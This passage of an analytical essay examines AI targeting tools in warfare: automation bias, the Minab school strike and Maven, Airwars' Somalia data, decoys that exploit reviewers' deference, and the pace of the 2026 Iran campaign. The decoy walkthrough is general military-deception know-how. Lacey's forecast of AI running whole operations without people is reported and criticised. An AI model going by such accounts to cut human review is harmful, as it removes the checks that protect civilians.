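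Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a much starker figure, writing that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. At that rate, reviewers would pass 18 to 24 of every 30 flawed plans. But the figure comes from earlier research, and acceptance depends heavily on the task and on how obvious the error is. The figure is therefore better treated as a warning than as an estimate of how often military staffs would miss errors.

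### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to both accidents, as did human errors. The Army's established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

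Kahn and colleagues compare two air-defence systems, the U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's Aegis. Both can track and engage targets automatically, but the Army's organisation encouraged crews to defer to the system, while the Navy's encouraged them to rely on their own judgement. They conclude that training, doctrine and certification can lead two services to use similar technology in very different ways. An army could therefore reduce automation bias by changing these practices, without changing any software.

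Relying on the crew is also dangerous. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had been fighting Iranian boats and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

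The Vincennes had no modern AI, but its crew had automated data and might have avoided the disaster if they had believed it. Putting a person in charge is therefore not enough under severe time pressure. The two Patriot accidents and the Vincennes show that crews can fail by trusting a system too much or too little, though these three cases cannot establish which error is more common.

### The Minab school strike

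On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 killed, citing UN and Iranian officials.

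The physical evidence suggests that the United States struck the school. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows play markings on the ground. The school had its own website.

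Most of what is public about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Los Angeles Times reports the following account from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation:

- The site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.
- Staff entered the site in Maven, the military's targeting software, with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
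- The order for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for checks. Work on target lists that once took hours took several minutes with Maven.
- Some people at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
- Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

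Hindustan Times and Zee News both attribute the findings to Bloomberg, so their reports do not independently confirm each other. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told the newspaper that the government is responsible for the data, but that users' expectations often differ from the contract. If so, the reviewers may have made an error of omission by relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

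In an earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say the error probably lay instead in a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the attack, but without comparing old and new images, they would have had little reason to doubt the listing.

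In both accounts, the intelligence was out of date. They differ mainly over how much reliance on AI contributed. No public evidence shows that an AI system misidentified the building from an image. Ten more minutes of review could have saved the school if reviewers had checked a recent image or searched the web, but might have changed nothing if they had only looked at the same record.

The cut in civilian-harm staff looks serious given how much it reduces the time available to review each target. Over a 12-hour shift, one person could spend about 43 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, while ten people could spend a little over seven minutes on each. But the officials say that commanders had also decided not to involve these teams, and that it is unclear whether a check would have raised questions about the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory.

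Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* later cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By September, the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote about them on 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot check how long anyone spent reviewing the site or what evidence the reviewers had.

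### Airwars' study of Somalia

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more common. A study with the monitoring group Airwars compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The journalist Namir Shabibi published it in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* and, on Airwars' site, as *Maven's dawn*.

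| | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them. Most of the rise in deaths, 35 of the additional 54, comes from the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 come from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

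More strikes could still be an effect of Maven, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. At about the same time, his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm they did.

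Information about which strikes used Maven is still classified, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used AI with those that did not. Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. That is a fair challenge to claims that it did, but the same data do not establish that AI caused the increase in harm. A country with similar strikes and the same new rules but no Maven would make a better comparison.

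The study's clearest example of the problem with review comes from Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later said he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show who was inside.

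### How decoys exploit deference

Decoys work better against a headquarters that trusts its software. Suppose an opponent puts an inflatable missile launcher in a wood and a transmitter beside it that imitates a launcher's radio traffic:

1. Image-recognition software marks the decoy as a launcher.
2. A separate sensor picks up the radio signal, and the system raises its confidence because two sources agree.
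3. The planning tool assigns aircraft, tankers and jamming to attack it.
4. A constraint checker confirms that the fuel and timing work.
5. The reviewer sees a sound plan against a target that two sensors have confirmed, and approves it.

Each step after the first makes the plan look more reliable, but none tests whether the launcher is real. Suppose one in five such sites holds a real launcher, so the odds are 1 to 4. The image match and the radio signal are each ten times as likely at a real site as at an empty one. If the two are independent, finding both raises the odds to 25 to 1, or a 96 per cent chance that the launcher is real. But if anyone who builds a decoy also adds a transmitter, the signal adds no information, and the odds are only 2.5 to 1, or 71 per cent. They are lower still if the opponent has built many decoys.

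Opponents can also hide real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. A plan built around a decoy may miss the real launcher.

Deception becomes more dangerous when many headquarters use the same software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that helps people notice deception. A decoy that fools one headquarters could fool every other headquarters using the same model, and checking the model with a second copy of itself would add little. A War on the Rocks article describes Chinese headquarters as an inviting target for deception because China's procurement documents present AI partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

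A reviewer can break the chain by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as tracks from a heavy vehicle or a second image showing that the launcher has moved. Collecting that evidence takes time and may require another aircraft or satellite. Reviewers with only 45 seconds are unlikely to ask for it.

### What the law and American policy require

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for a review. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the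 protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A crew with a missile two minutes away can check less than a staff that has days to prepare. A government will find it harder to argue that a longer check was impracticable if it chose the date of the attack and could have assigned more reviewers.

A United Nations fact-finding mission applied this duty to Minab and concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council,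 which received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on human judgment, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" as a number of minutes or a required level of understanding. It covers weapons, so software that only drafts plans for people to approve falls largely outside it. International talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap because, according to Bot Mutiny, the definition that states are discussing covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which leaves out Maven.

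The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says commanders and operators are generally supposed to independently verify targets that AI proposes, but warns that in practice they may defer to the software, according to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, says no American rule requires the military, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

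ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a system's design largely determines whether people can oversee it. It therefore proposes certifying a system before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where the system is likely to fail. For a planning tool, certification could include measuring how many flawed plans trained reviewers catch in the time they will actually have.

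### Building AI to help with the checks

The Minab case also supports an argument for using more AI. Albergotti points out that software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and process far more information than human reviewers, and that even an internet search might have revealed the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies, but there are no published figures on how many it finds or misses.

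Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures will repeat those errors faster, but AI designed to look for unchallenged assumptions could reduce them.

Software could also direct reviewers' time to the plans most likely to be flawed. Suppose reviewers have 12.5 hours to check 1,000 plans, 30 of which are flawed. If they spend 45 seconds on each plan and catch half of the flawed ones, 15 flawed plans pass. Now suppose a separate program first flags 100 suspicious plans, including 24 of the 30 flawed ones. In the same 12.5 hours, reviewers could spend five minutes on each flagged plan and about 17 seconds on each of the others. If they caught 80 per cent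 of the flawed plans in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, nine would pass instead of 15.

With this approach, reviewers may treat the absence of a warning as approval, as some people at Central Command reportedly did. The program also needs separate evidence, such as recent images or a register of schools, or it would repeat the planning tool's errors.

Some information needs less checking than a decision to attack. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. She also notes that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may cause no more than a detour, so a crew can usually act first and check later.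 A staff could set its review times according to the harm an error would do.

A headquarters could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting flawed plans among the real ones, then removing the flawed ones before anyone carries them out. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers caught 28 of 40 planted flaws, their estimated catch rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 82. The planted flaws should include outdated records and decoys as well as fuel errors, because reviewers good at finding one kind may miss the others.

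## Whether deciding faster wins wars

The fifth premise in the case for machine speed is that the side that decides faster gains the advantage. If that is always true, every extra minute spent checking a plan puts a force at a military disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on what the opponent can do in that minute and how much the commander could learn in it.

### How tempo is supposed to work

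Suppose the division crossing the river attacks in the north, and the defender spends 12 hours planning a counter-attack there. If the division has moved its main effort to the southern crossing by then, the plan is out of date and the defender has to start again. After this happens a few times, the defending units have received contradictory orders and their commanders no longer trust their picture of the battle. Boyd thought this kind of confusion could make an army collapse with most of its soldiers and equipment intact.

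In a simple model, changes large enough to ruin a plan happen at random, once every c hours on average. A plan that takes T hours to prepare then has a chance of e^(−T/c) of still being valid when the staff issues it.

| Average time between changes | Plan takes 12 hours | Plan takes 6 hours | Plan takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 61 per cent | 78 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 12 hours | 37 per cent | 61 per cent | 92 per cent |
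| 6 hours | 14 per cent | 37 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 3 hours | 2 per cent | 14 per cent | 72 per cent |

If an attacker can change the situation every six hours, a defender who needs 12 hours to plan is usually too late, while one who needs an hour is usually in time. Fast planning therefore helps a side keep up with an opponent as well as get ahead.

The attacker gains this advantage only if its forces can move as fast as its staff can plan. A division can't shift its bridging units between two crossings every three hours, though a cyber team might change targets in minutes. The moves must also disrupt the defender's plans. If the defender has already mined both crossings and ordered its gunners to fire at anything on the water, it has few decisions left to make, and the attacker gains little by planning faster.

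### War without time for people

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the tempo argument furthest in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He expects AI to control military operations entirely after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements. He argues that any country that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. Tadross and Jonker, by contrast, want commanders to remain on the loop.

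Lacey's prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. In the first seconds of his imagined war, software agents defend their own side's networks and attack the enemy's, while satellites do the same in space. Thousands of drone swarms then advance. Some drones are sent only to be shot down and report what destroyed them, which the next swarms use to plan their attacks. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones at the first, an agent immediately reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. The system also rewrites its own methods as it learns, so it may be far better at fighting by the end of the first day. A side that waits for a human decision gives the other side time to attack, adapt and attack again.

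People's two remaining jobs in this account are to decide whether to start the war and to write the commander's intent beforehand, in a document that Lacey thinks may run to tens of thousands of pages. Staffs would therefore do at least as much thinking as they do now, but they would do it before the war. The outcome would depend on whether they had foreseen the situations the machines would encounter.

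The argument is more convincing for networks than for objects that have to travel. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 50 km, so a ten-second pause for one human decision adds less than 1 per cent to the flight time. But if a person had to approve 1,000 decisions one after another, the pauses would total nearly three hours. Lacey has a good case against having a person approve each action, but a weaker one against having a commander make a few large choices, such as whether to continue the attack.

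Lacey's view of attrition is also hard to reconcile with Boyd's theory. He writes that war is always a matter of mathematical attrition, especially between AI systems, which cannot suddenly lose their will or confidence. But Boyd expected tempo to work largely by confusing the enemy and weakening its confidence. If machines are immune to both effects, the result may depend more on which side has more drones and missiles than on which decides faster.

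Lacey acknowledges that winning the machine battle may not end the war. The loser may refuse to accept defeat, both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, or the AI may fail in situations outside its training data. In any of these cases, he expects ordinary forces, including soldiers on the ground, to finish the war. His essay is a forecast and does not test the claim that pausing for a human decision is fatal.

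### Understanding before speed

Boyd's work supports the case for speed alone less than people often assume. One of his examples was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters did well against MiG-15s that could climb faster. Boyd credited the F-86's wide cockpit view, which let pilots see more of what was happening, and its powered controls, which let them switch from one manoeuvre to the next more quickly.

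In John Boyd's later work, orientation is the most important part of the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. Speed follows from understanding, since a pilot who understands the fight well can often act at once without comparing options. If the pilot misreads the fight, deciding faster only leads to the wrong move sooner.

Fast planning can help an opponent who is good at deception. Suppose an attacker feints at the northern crossing, and a defender with a planning tool sends its reserve north within the hour. A slower defender is still discussing the reports when the real attack begins in the south, so its reserve is better placed, though only by luck. Each feint gives the attacker another chance to draw the faster defender's reserve out of position, unless the defender's staff can tell a feint from an attack.

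Most planning tools speed up comparing options and writing orders. Tools that combine reports on one map may also help with orientation, if the reports are accurate. A commander who gets the order in a minute but still takes six hours to work out what the enemy is doing is not much faster in Boyd's sense.

### What a commander gains by waiting

Acting early also means acting on less information. Suppose a commander has to decide which of two river crossings is the enemy's main one. Acting now gives a 0.6 chance of choosing correctly. In an hour a drone will return with pictures that raise the chance to 0.8. A correct choice is worth 1 if the commander acts now, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the opportunity loses a share d of its value during the hour, waiting is better when

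0.8 × (1 − d) > 0.6, which means d < 0.25.

Waiting is therefore better than acting now if the opportunity loses less than 25 per cent of its value. If the enemy's growing bridgehead reduces that value by 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.72 and acting now is worth 0.6. If it reduces the value by 40 per cent, waiting is worth 0.48. In general, waiting is better when d, the fraction of value lost, is less than 1 minus the present chance of being right divided by the later chance.

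The limit depends on the stakes and the quality of the information. If a wrong attack does as much harm as a correct one does good, waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is below 50 per cent. If the pictures would raise the chance of being right only from 0.6 to 0.65, the limit falls to about 8 per cent, because the commander learns little by waiting. An opponent may also use the hour to build decoys, which could lower the chance of being right.

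A missile launcher that is about to drive away may be worthless as a target within the hour. A building will still be there, as the school at Minab would have been, although commanders planning a surprise attack may have other reasons not to delay. The best speed for making decisions therefore varies within a campaign.

Faster planning can also give a commander time to wait for better information. Suppose the counter-attack has to begin within 70 minutes. A staff that needs all 70 to plan it must start immediately, with a 0.6 chance of picking the right crossing. A staff with a tool that plans it in ten minutes can wait an hour for the pictures and still attack on time, with a 0.8 chance. The attack starts no sooner, but the commander is a third more likely to pick the right crossing. The staff with the tool could also use the hour to prepare a plan for each crossing, then choose between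 them when the pictures arrive.

This is probably the best argument for fast planning tools, because it doesn't depend on the faster side acting first. But the commander has to be willing to wait after the plan is finished.

### Choosing what to fight for

Speed in battle cannot make up for a war aim that fighting will not achieve. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 took more than five months to prepare and about six weeks to win. O'Connor counts that war among the few swift American successes since 1945, along with Grenada and Panama. In Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, the United States had better technology and far more firepower than its opponents, but its objectives shifted and the results were less decisive.

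Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, targeting systems mainly produce as many valuable targets as possible, without assessing whether striking more of them faster will win the war. A supporter of machine speed could fairly reply that nobody expects a targeting system to choose a war's aims, but a government that sees the number of strikes rising each day may find it easier to put off asking what the strikes are meant to achieve.

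### Artillery in Ukraine

The most widely quoted time from Ukraine is for GIS Arta, a program that takes reports of a target from drones and observers and assigns it to suitable guns nearby. Press reports in 2022 said it had cut the time from spotting a target to firing at it from about 20 minutes to about one. The figure came from people connected with the software and its users. They do not appear to have published the individual times, so it is better evidence of a large improvement than of exactly a 20-fold one. It also measures how quickly guns are matched to targets, which is a much smaller job than planning an operation.

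According to the same reports, GIS Arta contributed to one of the clearest Ukrainian successes of that spring. In May 2022, Russian troops tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets river on pontoon bridges, and Ukrainian artillery destroyed the bridges and dozens of vehicles. A Ukrainian engineer officer who said he had taken part said he had studied the river beforehand, worked out where the Russians would probably cross, and asked troops nearby to listen for boat engines. If he is right, the artillery could respond quickly because he had already understood what the Russians were likely to do.

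Within two months of the crossing, Russian forces had nevertheless taken the nearby cities of Sievierodonetsk and Lysychansk, helped by a large advantage in artillery. The war was still going on in August 2026, when Lacey wrote that Ukraine was making eight million drones a year and trying to double that number. Fast targeting has helped Ukraine fight a larger army, but Ukraine still needs guns, shells, drones and soldiers.

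### The pace of the Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is a much larger test. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel hit over 750.

The American military released running totals of targets during the campaign. It counted more than 2,000 after four days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gave a total of about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gave more than 11,000. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total above 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. Dividing the increase between totals by the number of days between them gives approximate daily rates.

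| Period | American targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | About 1,000 | About 330 |
| Days 5 to 13 | About 4,000 | About 440 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | About 2,000 | About 220 |

The totals are rounded, so the rates could be off by a fair amount. The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 273 a day for the last two weeks. Israel slowed down too. It dropped about 1,000 bombs a day early in the war, but The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's total rose only from around 10,000 to around 12,000 between 13 and 19 March.

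Even the lower rates were high by historical standards. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates that the two countries together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, more than the coalition against the Islamic State hit in its first six months. Israel averaged about 478 targets a day at the start of its war in Gaza. Only its attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024 began at a comparable pace, with 1,600 targets hit on the first day, but the daily rate fell to 280 later that week. Airwars warns that such comparisons are imperfect because some militaries count targets while others count strikes or bombs, and one target may take several strikes.

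Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, attributed part of the speed to AI. In a video of 11 March, described in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said that AI tools could turn processes that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that the tools helped leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and that people always made the final decision on what to shoot. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes him as saying that AI war planning let American forces engage targets at "the speed of thought".

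Cooper did not say which processes he meant. A search through intelligence reports could well take a few seconds instead of hours. But nothing in the daily rates suggests that planning an entire attack became thousands of times faster, as it would have with the same speedup.

### What set the pace

American planners had done much of the first day's work long before it began. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. CSIS likewise says that American forces were working from a long-standing list. Defense One (2026) lists headquarters, missile sites, air defences, communications and warships among the first targets. Planners could study many of these in advance, so the first day, which had the most strikes, also depended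 most on slow, deliberate planning.

Weapons and aircraft explain much of how the pace of strikes changed after that. CSIS thinks it eased after the first day because Central Command was saving its long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. Once Iran's air defences were weaker, aircraft could fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, and the pace rose between days 7 and 10. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, as aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original target list was running out.

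Guided weapons had reduced the number of flights needed per target well before the current AI tools. Hvylya's *Twice the air power of shock and awe*, citing The Economist, gives about 1,300 American sorties for the first day of the 1991 war, and Airwars counts 150 targets that day, or nearly nine sorties per target. In the first 29 days over Iran, Central Command counted about one combat flight per target. The sources may not count flights in the same way, and missiles that needed no aircraft hit some of the targets in Iran. Even so, a force that needs one flight where it once needed several can hit many more targets with the same number of aircraft.

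Lacey gives AI a larger share of the credit. He writes that Maven made targeting five times as fast and that adding Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, made it another ten times as fast. He thinks American forces could not have carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days without this speed. He cites no measurements for the two speed-ups, which together imply a 50-fold gain. If strikes had risen in proportion, American forces without the software would have hit only about seven targets a day, far fewer than the 150 a day they hit at the start of the 1991 war. Targeting may have become much faster, but it cannot have been the only limit on the number of strikes.

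An American campaign in Yemen in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Central Command already had Maven, but it struck only a little over 1,000 targets in 52 days, or about 20 a day. Yemen had fewer targets than Iran, and the command had fewer aircraft and different orders there. The rate in Iran was about 17 times as high because of these differences, perhaps with some help from newer software.

The best argument that AI contributed is that American forces kept up their strikes in the weeks after the first target list ran down. New targets take time because staffs have to identify them, confirm what they are and plan an attack on each. Airwars cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that, before AI targeting, Israel's air force ran out of valuable targets when it carried out 100 to 200 strikes a day. American forces kept up a higher rate for more than five weeks. CSET, a research centre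 at Georgetown University, notes that media reports describe Maven as a key reason they could sustain that rate. But Iran has a large conventional military and more than 4,000 times the area of Gaza, so its targets would have lasted longer even without AI.

A headquarters with the same aircraft and no AI could probably have carried out the first day's attacks from its prepared target list, but might have struggled to find enough new targets by the third week. Airwars concludes that it remains unclear exactly how AI contributed to American targeting. Outsiders could estimate how much it contributed only if Central Command published how many of the later targets were new and how much time passed between finding each one and attacking it.

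Iran's response gives some support to the tempo argument. DefenseScoop reports that by 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. According to CSIS, strikes on leaders may have disrupted Iran's command, which is the kind of paralysis Boyd had in mind. But American and Israeli forces were also destroying launchers, and Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles. Much of the initial disruption came from surprise and preparation, so it does not show that American staffs were deciding faster than Iranian ones day after day.

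### Warnings to aircrews

The clearest measured gain in the war came from passing on information. On the first day, Air Force Special Operations Command realised that Iranian air defences threatened its Reaper drones and other aircraft. The best intelligence about these threats was Top Secret, so crews could not receive it directly. People had to lower its classification and send it on, which took 20 to 30 minutes.

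*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes how a team of nine used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to the Secret level and deliver it to crews within two or three seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate that people went from doing each step to supervising the process. By his figures, the warnings arrived 400 to 900 times as fast as before.

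In the 20 to 30 minutes the old warning took to arrive, an aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km, so it could easily have flown into range of a missile. In the three seconds the new warning takes, it covers 250 metres. A warning can lose almost all its value in half an hour, so sending it faster is nearly always worthwhile.

Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days, but he gave no number. Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft by mid-May. Some of the aircraft that survived might have done so without the tool, so the time saved is better established than the number of aircraft saved. The result is also weak evidence about planning, because the bots did not have to choose a course of action.

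### A fast campaign and an unfinished war

A ceasefire took effect at the beginning of April. Cooper later said that American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders (The Washington Institute). Missile and drone attacks fell, and more than 155 Iranian vessels were sunk or damaged, which supports at least part of that claim. But nobody outside the government can compare the results with the official goals. *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found those goals are secret.

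The number of targets hit was a poor guide to how close the war was to ending. On 11 March, when American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". They went on to hit at least 7,000 more.

The fighting resumed in July. After Iranian attacks on commercial ships and an exchange of fire, Trump declared a later 60-day ceasefire over and ordered strikes near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026). About two weeks later, Cooper advised him to stop. Cooper said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted", according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026).

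O'Connor describes these as the targets in Iran, which makes the shortage sound wider than it was. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) shows that the exhausted list was for the campaign around the strait. About 20 per cent of the targets from Epic Fury remained. If the 13,000 already struck were the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 were left, which would take less than ten days to strike at Epic Fury's average rate.

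Officials had brought a new strike plan to the meeting that preceded Trump's decision to pause, so slow planning was not what held the Americans back at that point. Cooper argued that the limited strikes no longer had a purpose unless the president chose to return to major combat. Caine had also warned that the United States was short of the missiles it used to protect its forces and allies, and Oman was trying to negotiate a reopening of the strait. A faster planning tool could not have settled any of these questions, although it might have helped compare the likely results of each choice.

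The war had not ended by 4 December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions. A British naval centre had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. The White House said that the shipping lanes were open and that oil exports from the Gulf had recovered. Trump argued that an American blockade, which had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, made a deal unnecessary. A blockade works over months, so it depends less on fast planning than on ships, money and political patience.

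Iran's way of fighting also made American speed less of an advantage. Iranian officials privately admit that they cannot destroy American warships and do not want to restart an all-out war, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*. Iran has instead kept up steady attacks on merchant ships. It also claims to have mined the strait, though it rarely offers evidence that ships have hit mines. A force that only has to make a waterway dangerous, like the defender who has mined both crossings, does not need to answer each American move before the next one.

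Cooper's supporters say critics misjudge what was possible at the start. The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM chief Brad Cooper's ups and downs* reports his view that American forces could not clear the strait until they had dealt with Iran's main drone, missile and naval threats, which they expected to take at least a month. On this account, physical danger determined the order of the campaign, and deciding faster would not have opened the strait much sooner. General Kenneth McKenzie, a former head of Central Command, suggested seizing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, or using constant fire to keep Iranian forces from operating around the strait. Both ideas had drawbacks, and Trump did not want to lose marines or do lasting damage to Iran's civilian economy.

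Feldstein and Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, criticize what the government measured. Feldstein says it focused on the number of targets struck at the expense of the strategy needed to achieve American aims. Lewis says nobody can tell whether AI tools are making things better or worse unless somebody assesses the effects of the operations that use them. Cooper could be right that the campaign met its military objectives quickly, and Feldstein could also be right that meeting them did not bring victory. A slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles and led to more American deaths, but neither account gives a reason to think a faster one would have ended the war.

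## What happens when both sides speed up

As far as is publicly known, only the American and Israeli side used AI for planning on a large scale in the war with Iran. If both sides did, each would react within minutes to moves that the other's software had helped to choose. Tadross and Jonker rely partly on rigorous testing to contain the risk of escalation. But an army can test only its own software, and two well-tested systems can still escalate a crisis when they react to each other.

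### How a false alarm becomes a real crisis

Suppose two navies, North and South, face each other across a strait. North needs four minutes to detect a change, choose a response and get its forces moving, while South needs six. Both let software start small moves without approval. At minute 0 South tests a coastal radar, and North's software classifies the signal as preparation to fire. One of North's analysts will need 25 minutes to find the error by comparing the signal with recordings of earlier tests.

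| Minute | Side | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | South | Tests a radar, which North's software misclassifies |
| 4 | North | Launches fighters |
| 10 | South | Loads its coastal missile launchers |
| 14 | North | Jams the coastal radars |
| 20 | South | Sends aircraft to find the jammers |
| 24 | North | Assigns missiles to the launchers |
| 25 | North | The analyst reports that the radar test was harmless |

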